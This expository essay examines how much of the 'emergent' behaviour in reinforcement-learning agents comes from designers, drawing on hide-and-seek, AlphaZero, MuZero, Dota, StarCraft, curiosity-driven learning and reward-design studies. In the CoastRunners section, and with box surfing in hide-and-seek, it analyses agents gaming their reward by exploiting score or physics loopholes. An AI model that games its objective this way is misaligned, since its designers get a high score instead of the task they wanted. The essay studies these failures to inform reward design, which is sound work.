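According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts. They supplied boxes that agents could move and lock, and the agents used them as expected. The designers had already thought of using boxes as parts of walls, but the hiders still had to learn to place several boxes precisely before a deadline, with no guidance from the reward on how to do it.

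Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since hiders who locked the ramps away seemed to have taken the seekers' only useful tool. The seekers discovered surfing about 270 million episodes later. OpenAI says the agents found strategies its researchers did not know the environment supported. The designers had therefore supplied everything surfing required, including the movement rule, without realising what that rule allowed.

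Surfing was hard to find, even if, as Samuel might have said, it was in the program all along. It required a series of actions that earn no reward until the seeker reaches the shelter, and getting from ramp defence to surfing took the agents more than twice as much training as everything before. The researchers' surprise is weaker evidence, and how much it should count in a test of emergence is a separate question.

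In one variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders trapped the seekers instead. Both plans keep the seekers away from the food, so the researchers correctly predicted the behaviour's purpose but not its method. In another variant, the arena had a room in one corner and the hiders could not lock the ramp. They learned to take the ramp into the room before blocking the doorways.

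The second variant kept the threat from the seekers the same but made it impossible to lock the ramp, and the hiders found another way to keep the ramp from them. This suggests that training finds strategies suited to the particular rules, and that it could produce defences other than ramp locking. A similar test for surfing would be to retrain the agents with a movement force that works only on the ground. The method Baker and colleagues describe should no longer work, and the test would show whether the seekers find another way in.

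Baker and colleagues write that the space of strategies in their arena is "inherently bounded" and that play will probably not go beyond the six stages unless somebody extends the arena. OpenAI goes further on its web page, where it suggests that agents adapting to one another may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. Six stages in one arena are not much evidence for that. If the arena limits the number of strategies, people would have to keep adding to it, and they would share the credit for any new behaviour that followed.

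### Changing one ingredient at a time

Baker and colleagues also tested how the stages depended on the variety of the arenas. With randomly generated walls and the other randomisation in place, the agents went through all six stages. With less variety they went through fewer, and with no walls and no randomisation they went through only two. The reward never changed, so a description of the experiment that mentions only "the simple objective of hide-and-seek" leaves out the variety that most of the stages needed.

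This is likely because new strategies begin with lucky accidents, which some layouts make more common. For example, a seeker is more likely to find out what a ramp does if some games start with a ramp beside a wall. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a later study of the same game, similarly describes random variation as a way to increase the chance that at least a few environments lead to a new skill.

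The agents' discoveries also depended on the learning algorithm's batch size, which is the amount of experience it collects before it updates the policy. OpenAI measured batches in chunks of ten time steps and reports that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks never reached ramp defence in the number of episodes allowed. Batches larger than 32,000 chunks shortened the training time considerably but made little difference to the number of episodes needed. The agents with small batches had the same rules, objects and reward as the others. They might have reached ramp defence eventually, but people running an ordinary-sized experiment could easily have concluded that the game produced nothing so elaborate.

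The agents' progress also depended on the information given to the critic, whose estimates of future reward the algorithm uses as its baseline. In hide-and-seek, the policy receives nothing about objects and agents that are out of sight, but the critic receives the full state during training. When Baker and colleagues withheld the out-of-sight information from the critic too, the agents never got past ramp use.

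This probably happened because a critic with partial information cannot easily separate the effect of an action from luck. Suppose a hider locks a ramp away and the seekers then fail to find the hider. If the critic's input shows that the seekers were already heading the wrong way, it will have predicted a good result anyway, and the hider's action gets little extra credit. Without that input, the critic would credit the whole result to whatever the hider had just done. Millions of such errors make useful actions harder to pick out. The finished agents play without the critic, so they get no hidden information during the game, but their training used information that no player has.

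The designers normally had the agents share one set of network weights, so anything learned as a hider was stored in the same network as anything learned as a seeker. Training with separate weights for each agent still produced all six stages, but it took more episodes.

In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), other researchers used a similar approach in a different game of hide-and-seek. They retrained a hider from scratch after changing its speed relative to the seeker, rewarding it according to its visibility, making the seeker less predictable, or rearranging the obstacles. They chose these changes to give the hider an advantage or a weakness, then examined what it learned. Because each hider learned from scratch, differences between them can show which features of the environment lead to which strategies. Changing the speed of an already trained agent would show only how well its existing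 strategy works at the new speed.

### Where the boxes start

Later work on the game shows that the starting positions of objects can determine whether a strategy appears. Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original experiment, and Edwards used the arena with a room in one corner, where the two boxes start inside the room and the ramp and agents can start anywhere. They enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres across and doubled the length of each game to 160 steps. They expected the larger space to make discovery harder because an agent is less likely to move a ramp to a useful place by chance.

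They then compared random starting positions for the boxes and the ramp with positions chosen by a "teacher", a second learning program. They ran each version with at least eight seeds.

| Method of placing the boxes and the ramp | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher that seeks disagreement between two policies | 60% | 36% |
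| Teacher that seeks disagreement between two critics | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher that seeks large errors in the critic's estimates | 100% | 100% |

The teachers had no instructions about ramps. One, for example, compared the estimates of two critics trained on the same games from different initial weights. Where the estimates differed, the agents probably still had something to learn, so the teacher chose more starting positions of that kind. The players' reward and the rules of the game were the same in all four versions, but with random starting positions, most runs never reached ramp defence. It is therefore misleading to say that the rules of this larger game simply "produce" it.

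Kanitscheider and Edwards also remark that finding the exact environmental conditions that lead to interesting skills is often slow and laborious. This suggests that researchers try arenas with different sizes, objects and rules, and mostly report the ones that produced interesting skills. People may therefore have done some of the search that led to an emergent strategy before the reported training began.

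*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game to show why starting positions matter so much. Two players play rock-paper-scissors for up to n rounds. The first player gets 1 point only if it wins all n rounds, and the game ends with no reward as soon as it draws or loses. If both players choose at random, the first player wins a round with probability 1/3 and all n rounds with probability 1/3ⁿ. With ten rounds, that is one game in 59,049, so the learner almost never receives a reward.

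Suppose instead that training can start just before the last round. A reward then comes in about one game in three, and the learner soon learns the value of that position. It can then start one round earlier and treat reaching the last round as its reward, and so on back to the beginning. The practice needed grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially, while the full game and its best strategy stay the same.

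Chen and colleagues restarted some hide-and-seek games from positions that the agents had already visited, especially those where the critics' estimates were changing quickly or disagreed. While hiders were learning to build a fort, for example, the method favoured positions with a hider already near a box. In the version with the corner room, agents trained this way went through all four stages with half as much experience as ordinary self-play required. The number of episodes that a strategy takes is a poor measure of how inventive the agents were, because people can halve it by changing where games start.

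### Has anyone repeated it?

The closest replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors. Mei and colleagues used the same network, environment settings and algorithm settings as Baker and colleagues. Their agents went through running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps up to five times faster than in the original experiment. Mei and colleagues could not reproduce the results with other publicly available training systems, which could not handle the necessary batches of about 320,000 time steps.

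The designers also doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the games. The agents still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. This shows that the first four stages do not depend on one exact playground size, at least when training is on a very large scale (the larger run used more than 15,000 processor cores).

These repetitions are not fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote the original paper, *SRL* and the work on starting positions, and *AutoDIME* also shares an author with the original. The four stages that these projects report end with ramp defence. The evidence for box surfing therefore comes mainly from the original experiment, although it is the strategy that people most often cite as a surprise.

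### Would curiosity have done the same?

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with count-based exploration to find out whether agents needed competition to learn to use the objects or could learn by exploring alone. Count-based exploration is one of several methods that give agents a form of curiosity. The program counts how often the agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching states it has rarely visited. In a common version, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

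When agents earn a bonus for reaching new states, the designer has to decide what counts as a state. In one version, Baker and colleagues defined the state as only the positions of the boxes on the floor. The agent could then earn the bonus only by moving boxes to new places, and it moved them a lot. In another version, the state included everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe, including their own positions and movements. The agents could then reach new states without touching a box, and they interacted with the boxes much less.

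The box-moving in the first version came fairly directly from the designers' choice to count box positions. Hide-and-seek's reward has no term for box positions, but its agents still used boxes in ways that people can recognise as building a shelter. The agents trained to explore pushed objects around with no obvious purpose. This supports the claim that competition contributed something the reward formula did not specify.

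The comparison with a novelty reward does not show that competing agents had no guidance towards using boxes. The hide-and-seek reward depends on whether seekers can see hiders, and boxes are the main movable things that block their view. If the boxes were transparent, the reward formula would be the same, but agents would have much less reason to build with them. Baker and colleagues also judged by eye which behaviour was more relevant to people, which gives a reward for hiding an obvious advantage over one for novelty.

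### How far the skills transfer

"Tool use" could mean that an agent understands what boxes and ramps are good for and can use them for other purposes. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. The agents had to count objects that moved out of sight, lock a box and return to where they started, lock several boxes in an order they had to discover, move boxes to marked positions, and build a shelter around a fixed cylinder. The researchers trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents pretrained with count-based exploration and agents trained from scratch.

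The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups on the two locking tasks and on moving boxes to marked positions, but slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting. On shelter building, they reached the same final score as the agents that started from scratch but learned a little more slowly.

The shelter result is the most informative because these agents had spent millions of games building shelters. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could place objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill in other contexts after a little further training. Its researchers suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt. The ability to position a box, for instance, may depend on signals about seekers and preparation time that are missing from the new task.

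The hide-and-seek agents therefore used tools in the sense that they moved objects to achieve something the reward favoured. The tests give little reason to think that the agents had a general idea of a wall or a ramp, so the evidence for discovery is specific to this game. Self-play found an effective series of actions, which is an achievement even if the agents could not apply it elsewhere.

### The same game with a pretrained model

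A recent version of the game uses an almost completely different learner. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on a model already trained on vast amounts of web data. One hider prepares the arena and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the agents review the round and write notes for later ones, instead of training the network further.

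The hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and the seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by the tenth, after at most 50 games. One seeker fell short on its first jump, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. Chi and colleagues compare these results with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of the original, and in their abstract they call the difference a substantial gain in learning efficiency. In the body of the paper, however, they caution that the numbers are not a direct measure of efficiency, because the original agents began with random weights while theirs already had knowledge of objects, tools and geometry.

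The experiment is more informative as a test of replacing the learner. A very different learner, with different observations and actions, also used panels for shelter and ramps to cross walls. This suggests that a good deal of the credit for these two strategies belongs to the arena, which offers few other ways to keep a seeker out or to get in. But the pretrained model may have learned the strategies from its training data, which almost certainly included descriptions of forts and ramps and may well have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment itself. Adding an unfamiliar object, whose use the agents could learn only by trying it, would help to show whether they can discover a strategy without having read about it.

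## How much do game-playing agents start with?

The researchers who built the hide-and-seek arena chose its boxes, ramps and locks, and those choices shaped what the agents learned. Nobody designed Go or chess for learning programs, since the rules are centuries old, and a reward for winning doesn't specify how to win. Programs that learn these games by playing themselves are therefore the strongest case for crediting the learning algorithm.

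The most famous surprise in Go came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and its 37th move in one game surprised both him and the commentators. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), people still discuss that move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. But this version of AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves, so its play was partly built on theirs, and the move is not the best example of knowledge an agent found by itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

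### Learning Go from the result

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo Zero's only reward was 1 for winning or −1 for losing. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it progressed from random moves to expert play with so little feedback.

A neural network takes the position on the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. A separate program, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. For each move it keeps the network's probability P, the number of times N that it has tried the move, and the average Q of the network's estimates for the positions that followed. At each step it tries the move with the highest value of

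Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Suppose the search has tried one move nine times, and that move has an average estimate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.6. A second move, which the search has never tried, has a starting estimate of 0 and a probability of 0.3. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the first move scores 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16 and the second scores 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the search tries the second move next. Once the search has tried a move many times, U is small and the choice depends mostly on Q.

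After 1,600 of these simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often it tried each one. This choice is usually stronger than the network's first guess, because the search has checked what might follow. Training then changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's own probability for that move. The first part improves the network's predictions of who will win, and the second makes its guesses more like the results of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network something better to imitate.

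After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on records of human games. This network was better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore added playing strength that imitating these records did not.

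AlphaGo Zero found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variants more often. It learned ladders late, although these capturing sequences, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn. As with the box in the corridor, the rules and the reward implied which moves were good, but human players had not found all of them in thousands of years.

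### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind next developed AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind used it to train separate networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly the same settings. After four hours of training, the chess network played better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Once fully trained, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72.

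Both papers describe this as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagrees. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes an agent's abilities as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a is its built-in algorithms, r its built-in ways of representing things, k its built-in knowledge and e its experience. On a truly blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. He argues that people supplied a good deal under all three headings.

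| Built-in item | How it helps | Evidence on how much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | The search uses them to work out what position follows each move and who has won | A later program, MuZero, learned to search without them |
| Tree search | Looks ahead before each move and gives the network better moves to imitate | Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 |
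| Board encoding | Presents the position as a grid, with separate layers for different kinds of piece | A different encoding of the moves in chess and shogi gave almost the same final result |
| Convolution | Applies the same pattern detectors all over the board | All the networks in the AlphaGo Zero comparison used it, so its effect is unknown |
| Symmetry of the Go board | Lets the program learn from rotated and reflected copies of each position | AlphaZero did without it and beat a version that had it, but trained on more games |

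The ratings in the table use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With a gap of 2,130 points, AlphaGo Zero without search would almost never beat the full program. Training did not produce the search procedure, so not all of AlphaGo Zero's strength was learned. But the network had still learned a lot, since without search it was only 89 points below the complete 2015 program that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. This comparison removes search only after training, so it does not show how strong a network would become if it never had search results to imitate.

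The evidence on symmetry is mixed for a different reason. A Go position has the same value when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero's designers could make eight training positions out of one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction and kingside and queenside castling differ. AlphaZero's designers left the technique out for all three games. At Go, AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, and its designers had made other changes too. The extra experience may have made up for the missing knowledge, which would fit Marcus's equation well.

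Convolution suits Go because a pattern of stones usually means much the same thing wherever it appears. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaZero paper that the network is a less natural fit for chess, where a queen can attack from across the board and a pawn's options depend on its row. The network worked for chess anyway, which suggests that it doesn't have to match the game closely. Marcus writes that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something similar, did as well with comparable training, but no experiment in either paper settles this.

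Choices about the network had large effects. The AlphaGo Zero researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. A residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, raised the program's rating by more than 600 points over the older design. Using one network to both choose moves and estimate who would win, instead of two separate networks, added about another 600. All four networks had the same rules, reward and training games, so the difference came from people's choices about the learner.

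### A program that learned the rules for itself

Part of Marcus's objection does not apply to MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019. Its search uses trained networks instead of the rules to predict what follows a move. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers change after a move, and a third uses them to estimate the result and suggest moves. Training requires only that the numbers lead to good predictions of rewards, results and moves, not that they describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and learned to play 57 Atari games.

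This shows that MuZero could play at that level without a copy of the rules inside its search. People still supplied the rules in another form, because MuZero practised in real games where a program enforced them, reported the result and listed the legal moves in the current position. But every agent learns in an environment with some rules, so the tree search, which MuZero's designers wrote themselves, is better evidence of how much the agent started with.

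Marcus contrasted AlphaGo and its successors with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which had no tree search and received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. He predicted that a system that could play both video games and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either system had. MuZero is a partial test of that prediction. It needed tree search and a system for learning a model, which the Atari agent lacked, but it needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

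Marcus's point about flexibility still applies to MuZero. AlphaZero's method works for several games, but each trained network plays only one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. A person who has learned Go can say whether a position is symmetrical or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaZero would probably need retraining even for a different board size. Calling the trained agent "general" is therefore misleading, though the word fairly describes the algorithm.

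The two sides agree about most of the facts. The AlphaZero paper has its own list of built-in knowledge, which includes the grid-shaped input, the rules, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. Marcus is right that this is not a blank slate. But neither list includes any guidance on strategy. Traditional chess programs do have such guidance built in, as hand-written scores for king safety and pawn structure, books of opening moves and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these, and it found the 12 most common human openings through self-play. People gave it the rules and a method of looking ahead, and it learned to judge moves through training.

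### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

A program trained without human games might still only rediscover what people already know. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that were missing from human chess and tested whether strong players could learn them.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, so that a position can contain more or less of it. For each concept, they used both the network and the tree search to look for the simplest direction that met a set of conditions. Some concepts concerned a single position, and others a plan over several moves. They then kept only the concepts that helped another AI agent that did not already have them and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

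In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to its first row to start regrouping its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only plan that kept its advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried positions of this kind before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. All four matched its choices more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. This is good evidence that the concepts were more than quirks of the network, since people could learn them from examples and use them in other positions. However, four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement over their earlier attempts may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

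The novelty filter can also count an idea as new when some players already know it, because it compares AlphaZero's games with a collection of human games in which that idea may rarely appear. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero never acquired those expectations. If so, the novelty was often in when AlphaZero used an idea.

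These results make it hard to argue that people supplied the program's strategies. Its designers gave it no human games, and some of its plans were unfamiliar even to former world champions.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Video games with many players or units are longer than board games and hide much of the action from each side. People gave the best-known programs that learned these games considerably more help.

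OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. A game lasts tens of thousands of steps, so an agent rewarded only for winning would get very little feedback about any one action. OpenAI therefore used a table of shaped rewards, which included points for earning gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying enemy towers, and a penalty for dying. The table also deducted points for killing an enemy hero, because a kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which were already rewarded, and the total would otherwise have been too high.

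Entries like these put human judgements about Dota into the training. Unlike potential-based shaping, they do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It would be misleading to say that OpenAI Five discovered the value of gold or towers, since its reward included both. But it had to learn how to get them and when to give up one for the other, and the table has no entry for most of the teamwork this takes.

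People also wrote fixed scripts that decided which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought, the order in which they learned abilities, and how they used the courier that delivers items. Credit for a clever purchase would therefore belong to whoever wrote the script. OpenAI also limited matches to 17 of the game's more than one hundred heroes.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, during which the game changed and the researchers kept altering the network and its inputs. To avoid starting again, they used what they called surgery more than 20 times, transferring the trained weights into a new network that initially played like the old one. They later trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings, which took about two months, and it beat the original in 98% of games. OpenAI Five's strength therefore did not come from the repeated surgery. However, the second agent also benefited from the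 ten months of work that produced its settings.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, got its human help mostly from data. It began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games, then improved by playing against many versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its main reward depended on whether it won or lost, much like AlphaZero's, but during self-play it was also rewarded for following opening strategies from human games and penalised for straying too far from the policy it had learned by imitating people. When the researchers removed the human data, the agents became much weaker.

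AlphaStar and AlphaZero were both rewarded for winning, but AlphaStar also learned from recorded human games, which were the most important thing people gave it. This makes an unusual strategy from AlphaStar harder to credit to training than one from AlphaZero, because someone would first have to check that it didn't appear in those games.

### Playing out of curiosity

Another way to find out how much a score contributes is to remove it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no reward from the game. Each agent instead received a reward for being surprised. A second network predicted what would come next, and the reward was the size of its error,

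‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here xₜ is the current image, aₜ is the agent's action and f is the prediction. The function φ turns the next image into a shorter list of numbers. As the network learns to predict a part of the game, the agent stops earning reward there and does better by going somewhere else.

Burda and colleagues used the game's score only to measure the agents' progress. The agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when φ had learned to pick out features that the agent could affect, and still did so in 70% when φ was a random network that never learned. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that practised in many copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged body began to move in a way that resembled walking.

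An agent that seeks novelty can earn points in a game even when those points are not part of its reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because designers arrange games so that new things keep appearing as a player makes progress. In Mario, for example, a player sees new scenery by surviving and moving through the level, so the agent follows a path laid out for human players. Much of what looks like self-directed learning may therefore come from game designers who knew nothing of the experiment.

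This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. One could test it by rearranging the levels so that progress no longer brings anything new, without changing the controls or physics. Some indirect support comes from a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where the curious agents did worse than random play, which suggests that novelty and points were not linked in those games. Random play is also a low standard, so beating it in 75% of games doesn't show that the agents played those games well.

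Burda and colleagues showed that an object in the environment can distract a curious agent from its task. They put an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with one reward for reaching the goal and another for surprise. With both rewards, the agent usually learned to reach the goal, while an agent with only the goal reward never found it. They then added a television that changed channel at random when the agent pressed a button. The next picture was always unpredictable, so the agent kept earning reward by watching, and learning slowed drastically. Some agents still found the goal consistently after a long time.

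### How the end of an episode gives away the goal

Removing the score still leaves some hints about the task. Most games end an episode when the player dies, and the learning algorithm usually receives a signal that no more reward will follow. Burda and colleagues point out that this signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score from a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. To stay alive it has to keep hitting the ball, and the ball breaks the bricks.

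The same thing can happen with a curiosity reward, because the reward is a squared error, which is never negative. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step from surprise and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying alive forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and dying is worth 0. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to survive, even though nobody added a reward for survival. If the reward were negative on every step, the agent would do best by dying as soon as possible.

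Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal. In their version, death is an ordinary step that takes the agent back to the start of the game, and the algorithm keeps counting the rewards that follow. Dying reduces those rewards only because the agent has seen the start many times and finds it less surprising than the rest of the game. Suppose the first 100 steps after a restart earn only 0.02 each, and later steps earn 0.1 again. Dying is then worth about 4.9, roughly half of the 10 the agent could have had by surviving. In the experiments, agents learned to avoid death for this reason.

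Removing the end-of-episode signal separates two reasons an agent may survive, which earlier studies of curiosity had mixed together. The signal may act as a penalty for dying, or the agent may have learned that the start of the game offers little that is new. The second reason still depends on the game's designers, who decided that death sends the player back to the beginning. But the researchers no longer add a hint of their own, so it is more accurate to say that an agent learned from curiosity alone.

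### Longer games

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in their benchmark paper *GameBoyWorlds* that games for the Game Boy, a handheld console, are much more complex than Atari games and "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone". This is consistent with the Atari results, which measured whether agents scored higher than random play, a much easier test than finishing a long game.

Their claim is reasonable. In Pokémon Red, one way to enter a certain city is to give its thirsty guards a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A curious agent might buy the drink because doing so leads to a new screen, but many other actions also lead to new screens. A reward for novelty doesn't make this one more important or direct the agent to carry the drink back to the guards.

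Ashok and colleagues had curious agents practise from saved positions in episodes of at most 30 button presses, which is under ten seconds of play. They wanted to collect interesting moments, and the agents did find some of the games' basic actions, such as placing a bomb in Bomberman. They did not test the claim by having the agents try to finish the games, and it is unknown whether a much longer run would finish any of them.

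The experiment also shows how a designer's knowledge can get into a curiosity reward. A new line of dialogue changes only a small part of the screen, so an agent that looks for new images has little reason to read it. Ashok and colleagues therefore marked where text appears in each game and, for some agents, used the reward

r = 0.75 × text novelty + 0.25 × image novelty.

Suppose a new line of dialogue has a text novelty of 1 and an image novelty of 0.05. Its reward is 0.76 with this formula, but would be only 0.05 if images alone counted. People decided to reward conversation, though an agent trained this way may look as if it has developed an interest in conversation by itself.

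### The boat that went in circles

A game's score can also lead an agent away from the purpose of the game. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players normally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The researchers used that score as the reward, assuming it would lead the agent to race.

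The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that each target is worth 10 points, a full race passes 40 of them, and a circle through three targets takes ten seconds. The race is worth 400 points. The circling boat passes that total on its fourteenth circle, after a little over two minutes, and can continue for as long as the game allows. The reward has no term for circling, but circling earns more points than racing because hitting targets scores points and the targets reappear.

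The agent's high score is good evidence that the incentive was real and that the agent hadn't simply failed to learn. It doesn't show that circling in that lagoon was the best possible policy, because human players were trying to win the race, so their scores are a poor guide to the highest possible score. Finding the lagoon and timing the turns were the work of the learning algorithm. The incentive came from the game's makers, who wrote a score for players who already wanted to win, and from OpenAI's researchers, who gave that score to an agent with no other goal.

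Either the game's makers or the researchers could have removed the incentive to circle. If the makers had stopped the targets from reappearing, circling would have earned nothing after the first lap, even with the same points for each target. The researchers could have left the targets unchanged and rewarded progress along the course instead.

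## How much of the designer's knowledge enters through shaping and trial and error?

A designer who finds a boat going round in circles will usually change the reward and retrain the agent. If the agent goes wrong again, the designer changes the reward again, and the published formula is the last version.

Suppose two laboratories publish the same short reward formula and the same video of a walker jumping over a hurdle. The first wrote the formula in an afternoon and trained the walker once. The second tried 40 formulas, threw out those that left the walker standing in front of the hurdle, and kept one that made it jump. Readers can't tell from the formula that the second laboratory chose it because it led to jumping.

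The second laboratory could learn at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information by picking one item from a fixed list of 40, which is tiny compared with the thousands of numbers in a policy network. But a little information can have a large effect. When Reda and colleagues compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, the choice conveyed less than two bits but determined whether their simulated body fell forward, walked or stood still. Designers also usually write new reward terms to correct failures they observe, rather than choosing from a fixed list, so each revision can add knowledge.

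Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. They also cite *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a review in which every publication reported designing its reward this way. The review thanks the researchers whose work it covers for answering questions about details, which suggests that their publications did not always contain enough information.

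Tuning a reward can build the designer's judgement about acceptable risk into it. Suppose a driving agent earns 10 extra points for taking a faster route and loses 1,000 for a crash. If it maximises expected reward, it will take the faster route when doing so adds less than 1 percentage point to the probability of a crash. If the designer dislikes the result and raises the penalty to 10,000, the limit falls to 0.1 percentage points. The new number reflects the designer's lower tolerance for risk, but a reader sees only a penalty for crashing.

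### Food and water in opposite corners

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto depart from this advice when they add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward. To find out what happens when experts depart from it, Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

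The agent has 200 steps, and on each one it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, which are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The plain reward, which matches the true score, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

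Booth and colleagues gave this task to 30 people from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used, studied or taken a thorough course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for an agent that finished in the top ten. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from an unshaped one.

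Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its true score with that of the best policy under the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this check when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) had written a reward whose best policy departed from the task. The calculation did not depend on how well any agent had learned, so the fault was in the rewards.

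The experts' remarks help explain the mistakes. Most (83%) ranked the four states by how good each seemed and gave the better states higher numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Half of the experts named a specific fault at least once before changing a reward, but others guessed, including one who said of a number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

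Another expert chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and that thirst is worse than hunger. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, a successful trip earns roughly 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way out, 10 while eating, and −9 on the way back, when the agent is hungry and thirsty. The total is about 3.7 points in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for drinking throughout. The trip also often fails, since the chance of covering nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

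Each number in that reward looks sensible by itself, but the expert had unintentionally made endless drinking the best policy. Someone watching the agent might mistake this behaviour for a quirk of training. Shaping therefore adds a designer's beliefs to training, including mistaken ones. Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, is only one form of shaping.

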